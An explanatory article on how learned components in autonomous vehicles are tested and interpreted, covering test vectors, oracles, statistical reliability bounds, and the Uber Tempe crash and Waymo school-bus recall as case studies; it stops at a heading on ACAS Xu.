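# Interpretable Learned Components in Autonomous Systems and the Use of Test Vectors to Check Them

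## Learned components, test vectors and specifications

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a drone, that senses its surroundings and acts without a person constantly steering it. Its software processes data from sensors (cameras, radar, lidar laser rangefinders) and controls actuators (steering, brakes, control surfaces). In many of these systems, engineers have trained part of the software on data instead of writing it. This part is called a learned component, and it is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. A training program adjusts the constants in this chain, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

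*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025), which covers the engineering problem as it stood at the end of 2024, describes two jobs that learned components do. A perception component turns sensor readings into a description of the scene. Its network trains on a large collection of images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and labeled them. A decision component turns that description into an action, such as a path or a braking force. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, first in a simulator and then on the real machine. A hand-written planner can also do this job.

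When a self-driving car's camera records a frame on a city street, the perception component might output "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, moving right". Another module merges this with the radar and lidar readings, the decision component outputs "slow to 20 km/h", and a controller converts that into brake pressure. Some designs have more components. One typical self-driving architecture that the National Academies reproduce has eight separate vision components before the merging step. Other designs have fewer, and some engineers train a single network to go straight from camera image to steering angle. In all of these designs, an error near the sensor can affect how the car brakes or steers, although later stages sometimes absorb it, as when one bad frame falls between many good ones.

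### Why trained weights break the usual method

Engineers who build aircraft controls or railway signalling follow a procedure they draw as a V. Down the left side, they list the hazards, estimate how often and how badly each could do harm, and determine what level of risk society will tolerate. They then write requirements that keep the system below that level, and turn these into a design and then code. Up the right side, they test each piece against the requirement it came from.

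Suppose a car is required to apply full braking if an obstacle lies within its stopping distance. A programmer implements this requirement as a comparison between two numbers. An inspector can find that line of code, check that the comparison is the right way round, and run one test on each side of the threshold. If the car later fails to brake, an investigator can trace the output back to the line, and the line back to the requirement, to learn which of them was wrong.

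A trained network has no line of code for "brake for obstacles" that someone could inspect. Its behaviour comes from all its weights together, often millions of them, and no single weight stands for that rule. A conventional component has a written functional specification, as the National Academies put it, whereas the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible lidar reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the response to an input between two training examples should lie sensibly between the two correct responses. Some learning methods make this hard to ensure.

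The tools for checking ordinary code do not carry over well to learned components either. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a neuron lacks the clear meaning of a program variable. Testers of conventional software measure the share of a program's statements that their tests run. Researchers have built the analogous measure for neurons, but a high score on it may have nothing to do with the property that matters.

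Training can also produce rules that are not in the requirements. The National Academies mention a network for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear. It learned this rule because the bears in the training photographs happened to be standing in snow.

### Test vectors, and why the expected output is hard

A test vector is a chosen input, or a setting of input parameters, together with the output or behaviour that counts as correct. Some engineers use the term for the input alone, but the fuller sense is more useful. The term is familiar from hardware, where a chip tester applies a pattern of ones and zeros to the input pins and compares the pattern on the output pins with the one the design specifies. Testing a two-input AND gate exhaustively takes four such patterns.

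A login check, one of the simplest software examples, takes a username and a password and returns 1 to let the user in or 0 to keep them out. A tester might write three test vectors: Ana with her real password, expected output 1; Ana with a wrong password, expected output 0; and two empty fields, expected output 0. The expected outputs are obvious because the function should return 1 exactly when the password matches the one stored for that username. This rule determines the correct output for every possible username and password, including pairs nobody will ever test.

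If one colour camera frame, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, replaces the two fields, the input becomes a vector of about 6.2 million numbers, three per pixel. The test is formally the same, but the expected output is now the hard part to produce. For a perception component, a person has to look at the frame, decide whether the dark shape by the kerb is a child or a bin, and draw a box around it, and two people will draw slightly different boxes. For a steering network there may be no single right answer, because the angle a human driver chose is one of many acceptable angles. Networks are trained for such tasks largely because nobody can write the equivalent of the login rule, a formula over 6.2 million numbers that is true exactly when the picture contains a car.

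Almost every possible list of 6.2 million pixel values is visual noise that no camera would produce, so randomly chosen inputs are useless for testing. Testers therefore often describe a scene by a few semantic features, which are properties people have names for (time of day, rain, a car in the same lane 40 metres ahead), and use a simulator or an image generator to produce the pixels. The test vector then consists of the values of those features and the behaviour that counts as correct. In closed-loop testing, where each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image, a single test vector may cover an entire simulated drive.

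### Specifications and oracles

A specification is a statement of which outputs or behaviour are allowed for which inputs, precise enough to check. An example is "For a car between 5 and 80 metres ahead, in daylight, the estimated distance is within 10 per cent of the true distance", whereas "Drive carefully" is too vague to check. The distance example includes the conditions under which it applies. A specification for a vehicle generally must include them, because engineers design every vehicle for a stated range of roads, weather, light and speeds, called its operational design domain.

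Pezzè and Young (2008) observe in *Software Testing and Analysis* that specifications contain mistakes because people write them, and that a system can conform to its specification and still fail its users. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the system serves its real purpose.

Each test then needs an oracle, the software testers' term for whoever or whatever decides if the output was right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, though it may give no verdict on some tests. The paper compares real oracles with an imaginary perfect one, which always gives the right answer but is unknowable except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct and complete if it accepts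 everything that is correct, but in general no oracle is both.

Learned components have few practical sources of an oracle. The best is a reference table that already holds the right answer for every input on a grid. Such tables are rare, but ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for drones, has one. A rule such as "a car must never enter a junction on red" can check some of a component's behaviour, though rules are better for checking decisions than for checking how a component interprets images. A simulator can supply ground truth. If it places a pedestrian at 30 metres, it can automatically check the perception component's distance estimate against that figure, but the result is reliable only to the extent that rendered pedestrians resemble real ones. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output, which is slow.

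Testers can also check a relation between two outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, they take a frame for which nobody knows the correct steering angle, add fog to it by image processing, run the component on both versions and require the two angles to agree closely. If the angles differ a lot, at least one is wrong, although the test cannot show which. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes DeepRoad, an early tool that works similarly by changing the weather and surroundings. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes Decictor, which makes small changes to the driving scene that leave the best path unchanged, then searches for cases in which the vehicle departs from that path.

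The method takes little effort, but a network that steers straight ahead whatever the image would pass every such test. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the relation is not sound. It may not be complete either, since a good driver behaves differently in thick enough fog.

None of this is close to solved. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, and only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists, which is the usual case for a camera network on a real road. In 2026, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing* still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in checking automated driving.

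### What a check can establish

Given an oracle, a check can support three quite different conclusions, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

Testing can most easily show that a failure exists. One counterexample, a concrete input on which the system violates its specification, proves this, assuming the oracle was right. Automated search for such inputs is called falsification. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the search may have been poor. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The most likely failure matters more than an arbitrary one to a manufacturer deciding what to repair.

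That estimate is an example of a second, statistical kind of conclusion, that failures occur below some rate. This kind of conclusion requires tests that resemble real use.

The strongest conclusion from checking a component is that it does not fail on any input in a defined set. When the set is too large to test every input, only formal verification, a mathematical proof, can establish this, and the proof's usefulness depends on how the set is defined. For example, a proof that no pixel change below a certain size alters the output does not show how the component behaves in snow. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof about any software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

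### How much a clean test record is worth

The statistical conclusion has a simple bound, and it explains a good deal of what follows in this field. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a test drawn at random from real use. Bensalem and colleagues write this quantity as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

*p* = Σ [1 if the output on *x* is wrong, otherwise 0] × (probability of meeting *x* in use)

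Both factors are awkward. The first needs an oracle. The second, the operational profile, needs knowledge of how often each situation comes up on the road. Suppose for the moment that testers have both, and that they run *n* independent tests without a single failure. The chance of a record that clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were large, such a record would be very unlikely. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which its chance has dropped to exactly 5 per cent:

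(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 4,000 clean runs the bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075 per cent, about one failure in 1,300 runs. If each run stands for one encounter with a pedestrian, and a fleet has 10,000 such encounters a day, the record is compatible with seven or eight failures a day. The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

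The same reasoning applies to machines that run continuously, with hours of operation in place of tests. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the requirement for each safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers use these four levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, to rank how much depends on a safety function. The last row below applies Ladkin's formula to the target for civil airliners, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

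| Target: failures per hour below | Clean hours at 95% confidence | Clean hours at 99% confidence | Years on a single unit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million (SIL 3) | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million (SIL 4) | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| 1 in a billion (airliners) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

The airliner target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

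Even with many test units, testing can take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for the first failure when the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than the airliner target. The wait is more than a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. They also noted that testers must determine whether every output is correct, so testing often runs slower than real operation. It may run much slower for a camera network, where a person judges the outputs.

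Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different method. They calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge of the software should believe after it has run for *t* hours without failure. The observer should give it a one-half chance of running for another *t* hours without failure, for example another 1,000 hours after the first 1,000.

These figures are the favourable case, since they hold only under conditions that real test campaigns tend to break:

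- The tests must be independent. Four thousand consecutive frames from one drive are closer to a single test than to 4,000.
- They must come from the same mix of situations as future use. Tests that someone chose because they looked difficult are good for finding failures and give no rate. Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that one rare combination of inputs switches on. A history without that combination looks perfect, and a new customer whose equipment sends it now and then will see failures.
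- Testers must notice every failure, so the oracle has to be complete in its coverage and right each time.
- The system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long clean run gives confidence that it did not. Retraining a network can change every weight at once.

Ladkin also warns about influences nobody thought to record. The developers of one program assured its assessors that they had carefully avoided any dependence on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

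### Three things people call interpretable

If nobody can run three billion hours of tests, then in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation the missing confidence can only come from what the observer had good reason to believe before testing began, such as knowledge of a simple and well-understood design. This is the best argument for being able to read a learned component. "Interpretable" has several senses, and they are not equally useful for this purpose, but in each sense a person can read what the component has concluded or will do, and can check that reading.

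Some systems have readable intermediate outputs. For example, the perception component may pass an object class and a distance to the decision component. This helps most with diagnosis. After a collision, an investigator can check whether the system had registered the pedestrian, and so learn which component failed. A tester can also rerun the scene with the true distance in place of the estimate. Readable outputs ease the oracle problem too, because testers can check a distance with a simulator or a tape measure. They don't let testers predict the distance estimate on an untried frame, because the network that produces it is still opaque.

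Other models are simple enough to read in full. The standard example is a small decision tree, a chain of questions such as "is the gap under 20 metres?" and "is the closing speed over 5 metres per second?" A reader can follow the branches for any input, and this is the only one of the three kinds that directly supports predictions about untested inputs. The thresholds also show where to put tests, such as one on each side of 20 metres. No one can keep a tree with ten thousand branches in mind, and a reader can't interpret a question about the brightness of a single pixel, so the approach suits decision components whose inputs are already distances and speeds.

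The third practice is to leave the model opaque and attach an explanation to it. One common technique is to cover a small patch of the image in grey, run the network again and record how far its score for "bear" falls. Repeating this across the image produces a map of the regions the score depends on. Other methods produce a sentence of justification, or trace an output back to the training examples that influenced it most. These explanations are mainly useful for choosing tests. If the map highlights the snow, the engineer can hypothesize that the network relies on it, and test this by pasting the same bear onto grass.

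Explanations need to be tested by changing the input, because an explanation can be plausible and wrong. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output, so changing that cause changes the output. If a heat map attributes the label "bear" to snow, but the model still labels the bear correctly on grass, the snow was not the reason. The National Academies recommend combining explanations that let engineers examine which image regions were responsible with mutation tests that alter backgrounds and other irrelevant inputs. They compare explanations to debuggers, which find faults but take a lot of skilled labour, and list more scalable methods among ten gaps in present research.

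### The state of the engineering problem

Learned components still make far more errors than the common safety baseline of one in a billion allows. The National Academies compare that baseline with the best accuracy they cite on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which is 97.0 per cent, from a 2019 network. The comparison is rough because ImageNet errors are counted per photograph, while engineers usually state the baseline per hour, and newer networks do better. But the two error rates differ by seven orders of magnitude, more than any plausible choice of units could explain, and the committee concludes that present learning methods cannot close the gap alone.

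One proposal is to build a safe system out of unsafe parts. Radar and lidar cover for the camera, and components report how uncertain they are, so that the car slows down when the vision system cannot identify an object ahead. If their errors were independent, six channels that each miss 3 per cent of objects would all miss the same object less than once in a billion times. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the errors will not be independent, because some inputs are hard, and a channel is more likely than average to fail on an input that another channel has failed on. In experiments with separately written versions of the same program, reliability improved by much less than independence would imply.

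The added safeguards are often learned components themselves. A car that may drive only in good weather needs a detector for bad weather, and that detector also makes errors. A novelty detector, which should flag objects unlike anything in training, works only if the training data varied in the same ways that future surprises will. The National Academies state that engineers cannot check this before deployment.

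For perception, the committee writes, "verification is forced to rely on testing" because formal proof methods are not yet adequate. It reports that the leading methods of 2023 worked on networks for small benchmark images, and that these networks were orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models then in use. The methods handle simple pixel disturbances, but the changes that matter most on a road, such as weather, are hard to express in that form, according to the committee.

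The committee wants engineers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto a motorway, and to set an accuracy target for each based on the harm an error could do. It also wants a separate team to collect the test data. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, likewise calls for test data that cover every defined operating scenario and share nothing with the training data. Testing by scenario is better than relying on a single average score, in which good results on common cases hide bad results on rare ones.

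This is hard to reconcile with another of the committee's recommendations. Vehicles keep encountering things on the road that no training set contained, so the committee also wants engineers to continually detect new things, collect data on them and retrain. Retraining seems unavoidable, but it produces a different component each time, and the hours the old component ran without failure do not automatically count as evidence for the new one. The National Academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate a learned component once it is part of a larger, deployed system.

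## Two road failures: Uber in Tempe and Waymo at school buses

Readable intermediate outputs help most after something has gone wrong, and the best-documented public example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a converted Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street. The road was dry and lit. The car was going about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone and she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

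The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how Uber's software worked and what it computed in the seconds before the crash.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their readings to detect objects and gave each one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using a goal that depended on the label and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it). For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

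Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's history. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross by extrapolating from their speed, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

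| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, since the history was gone | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and the left lane | Continued |
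| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, since the history was gone | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found steering around her impossible; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |
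| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system logged no sensor faults during the trip. Yet for four seconds the system predicted no path for her that crossed the car's, while she walked steadily towards its lane. The software had recorded the positions it needed to infer her direction, but it discarded them each time it changed her label.

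Uber deliberately built in the one-second wait, which it called action suppression. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited a second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber wanted to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

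The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. At 20 metres per second, a car that obeys both of Uber's limits needs about 42 metres to stop, including about 26 while its braking builds up. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away. If the software had kept the history and predicted a crossing by then, the car could have stopped in time with ordinary braking, and the emergency rules would never have applied. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car could have braked harder than Uber's limits permitted, so a different design could have done better. But the prediction fault mattered more, because it used up the time when ordinary braking would have worked.

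The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Everyone expected the software in this test programme to fail sometimes, and in the NTSB's view Uber did not have enough protection for when it did.

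### What the log could and could not explain

Investigators could describe the failure this precisely because the software computed labels and predicted paths in separate steps and recorded both. If Uber had trained a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands, the log would have held only images of a dark street and commands to keep going. Investigators would have known that the car failed to brake but little about why.

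The investigators still depended on Uber, the developer. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings, and the chief of staff of its self-driving division was a member of the group responsible for the annex. The NTSB checked speeds and other vehicle movements against Volvo's own recorders. It could not check the labels this way, because Uber had switched off Volvo's pedestrian detection and Volvo's module for those systems had recorded nothing.

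The log also doesn't show why the software chose these labels. The NTSB made no finding that Uber's software had met few examples of a woman pushing a bicycle, seen from the side at night, though that is an easy guess because the shape is unusual. It said only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. It mentioned machine learning as a general feature of such systems, without saying whether a trained network assigned these labels. Engineers normally use one for this job, but whether a learned component was at fault in Tempe is not public.

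The faults that the NTSB could explain look like ordinary design rules. The system discarded an object's history when its label changed, gave jaywalkers no goal, and waited a second before braking. These rules made the whole car depend on a label staying constant. Uber could have fixed this without a perfect classifier by building a prediction stage that could cope with an imperfect one.

### Test vectors that would have exposed the fault

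Each of these rules suggests a test, and most of the tests are cheap.

| Input | Correct behaviour | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| An object moves steadily across the lanes while its label switches every half second | The predicted path continues across the lanes, whatever the label | Discarded history |
| A correctly labelled pedestrian steps off the median, far from any crosswalk | The predictions include a crossing | Missing goal |
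| At night, a person pushes a bicycle across the road 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph | The car slows in time, using ordinary braking | Failure of the whole chain |
| An obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, too late for the car to stop | The car brakes immediately and as hard as it can | One-second wait; no braking to soften an impact |

Engineers can run the label-switching test without images or road driving. They give the prediction stage a list of positions with changing labels, then compare its output with the output for the same positions under a constant label. This is a metamorphic test, which checks how two outputs relate, so engineers don't need to know exactly where the object will go. They can write the test only because the label is a readable value that passes from one component to the next.

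The situation these tests cover was foreseeable before the crash, though the accident report makes them easy to write. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. By the 3/*n* bound, that many runs without a failure would limit the failure rate only to about one in 17,000 runs. Operators were also there to take over when the software got into trouble, so a count of crashes alone would miss failures.

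After the crash, Volvo and Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom each tested how the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would have handled the crossing. Uber had disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crossing, with different walking speeds and angles. The braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which is optimistic for a night scene. Thatcham then tested a real car of the same model, with its real sensors, using a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it, which supports the simulation's results.

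### Waymo and the stopped school bus

The law defines the correct behaviour at a school bus, whereas in the Tempe case a tester has to work out how early the car should have reacted. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers who approach a school bus displaying its stop signals to stop and stay stopped. The test vector is a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and the car should wait until both signals end. Short rules like this one are well suited to generating tests directly from traffic law.

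Waymo runs driverless taxis. On 22 September 2025, one of them came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the taxi stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media coverage. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

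Austin had better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and that they recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, the great majority by human drivers. The cameras are an unusually good test oracle because they work automatically and Waymo doesn't control them. By 20 November the district had documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* gives the district's figure for the rate as 1.5 a week. One car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district that Republic World (2025) quotes.

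The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

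Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, gives the company's account of the fault. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove off to clear the path. Stopping for buses and making way for them were both sound behaviors, but the fault came from how an older feature responded to the new predictions.

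Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update on every affected car that gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method is a trained network, or whether any part of the decision to move off was learned. Companies often use learned components for both jobs, but it is not public whether one was at fault here.

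### Violations after the fix

The Austin district complained of five violations after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. But the installation ran until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. A 20th citation is stronger evidence against the fix. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo had received it by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem.

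In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars, he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. He gave no results from the session, but said that afterwards "they had another two or three violations". By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

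The incident with the most public detail happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a Waymo agent in Michigan who could advise the car. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

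On 12 January the car acted on a person's wrong answer. As far as the preliminary account shows, this differs from the fault in the recall report, in which the car's software itself determined that it should make way. Even a perfect repair of the recalled fault could therefore have left the same violation possible by this route. The NTSB has not explained why the car needed a person's answer, or what its own perception component had determined about the lights and the stop arms. It is not public whether a learned component contributed by failing to recognise them.

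On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. Bot Mutiny, a news site that read the agency's filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that NHTSA found "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

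Most of the incidents came after the update, but the update may still have made violations less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year after it, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped a lot. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out the rate, because the agency has kept the total confidential.

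Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received "no citations since March". That is encouraging if it holds up, but citations are a poor measure of violations. In its recall report, Waymo traced the fault to an event on 22 September 2025 that its monitoring had caught but that led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

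Waymo's wider record gives its case some support. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and Waymo reported no collision from the recalled fault. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that her injuries were minor, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. Cars can have a good overall crash record and still have a fault at school buses, because stopped buses make up a tiny share of the miles. A car could also illegally pass stopped buses many times before a child is in its path.

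### What outsiders could learn in each case

Anyone can read what Uber's software computed about Herzberg, almost tenth of a second by tenth of a second. For the recalled Waymo fault, the public has only an explanatory paragraph from the company and no log from any incident. The paragraph identifies the feature, the release that disrupted it and the priority that Waymo changed. But a reader cannot check it against a recorded prediction or tell how many of the Austin incidents it explains. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, while the district alone had documented 19 incidents by 20 November, and the recall report does not account for the rest.

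NHTSA tried to get something close to the Tempe record. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, the agency asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, and for a brief explanation of each decision. Where the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from these, Waymo was to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced the decision. NHTSA was in effect asking for readable intermediate outputs, on the assumption that Waymo's system could produce them.

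The cases may therefore differ more in disclosure than in technology. The NTSB published a full reconstruction of Tempe after its investigation ended. Its school-bus investigation was still open in November 2026, and a final report could contain similar detail. Until then, the nearest equivalent is the remote assistant's logged exchange on 12 January. That one question and answer were enough to locate a failure that would have looked like the recalled fault on video alone.

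### Retesting after a software fix

Uber also simulated the crash scene, including Herzberg's known positions, with software from September 2018. The newer software labelled her a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her, according to Uber's results in the NTSB report.

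This is good evidence that the new software handled that scene in simulation, but weaker evidence about why. By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed how the software combined sensor data. The software also kept an object's history when its label changed, could treat crossing as a pedestrian's goal at any location, and no longer waited before braking. The September version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the old one never did, so better labelling may explain much of the success. To find out whether the discarded history was decisive, and so whether the explanation is faithful, Uber would have had to rerun the old software with only the history rule changed. The NTSB report describes no such run.

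Repeating a test also checks only one of many possible scenes. Engineers who know the exact scene can fix how the system handles it without fixing how it handles similar ones, even if they don't intend to cheat. Volvo's 20 variations are a better model for a retest than a single replay. An even better retest would vary the lighting, the clothing and the object being pushed, and would keep some scenes hidden from the engineers who write the fix.

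The parking-lot session in Austin had real buses and real sensors, but when failures are rare, an afternoon of testing without a violation is weak evidence that a fix has worked. Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin met 300 stopped school buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they would be failing at one bus in 200. If the session had included 100 encounters, unrepaired cars would have got through all of them without a violation about 60 per cent of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The figure of 300 is only an illustration, but the same problem arises with any plausible number.

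A parking-lot test also leaves out conditions from the incident of 12 January, which involved a four-lane road with a turn lane, other drivers passing the bus and a remote agent who gave a wrong answer. A test of the car alone would have missed the agent's role. The people who advise the car are part of the system that has to obey the law, so a retest should include them, ideally with some deliberately wrong answers to see whether the car still waits.

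The recall report gives another reason to repeat old tests. Waymo's cars had the feature for making way before August 2025, and the company says the fault appeared only when a release changed the predictions. Software engineers guard against such faults with regression tests, which are stored cases they rerun on every new version, including cases that seem unrelated to the change. A stored school-bus test might have caught the fault before release if it put the car where it seemed to be blocking the bus. Waymo has not published which school-bus tests it ran on the August release, and it reported "successful validation" of the November fix without describing the tests.

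Passing such tests would still leave the failure rate on the road unknown. To calculate it, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encounter stopped school buses as well as how often they pass them illegally. Its December 2025 letter asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle. With that number, NHTSA could use eight months without a citation to put an upper bound on the failure rate, provided that Waymo also counted violations that weren't ticketed.

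## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks with a written specification

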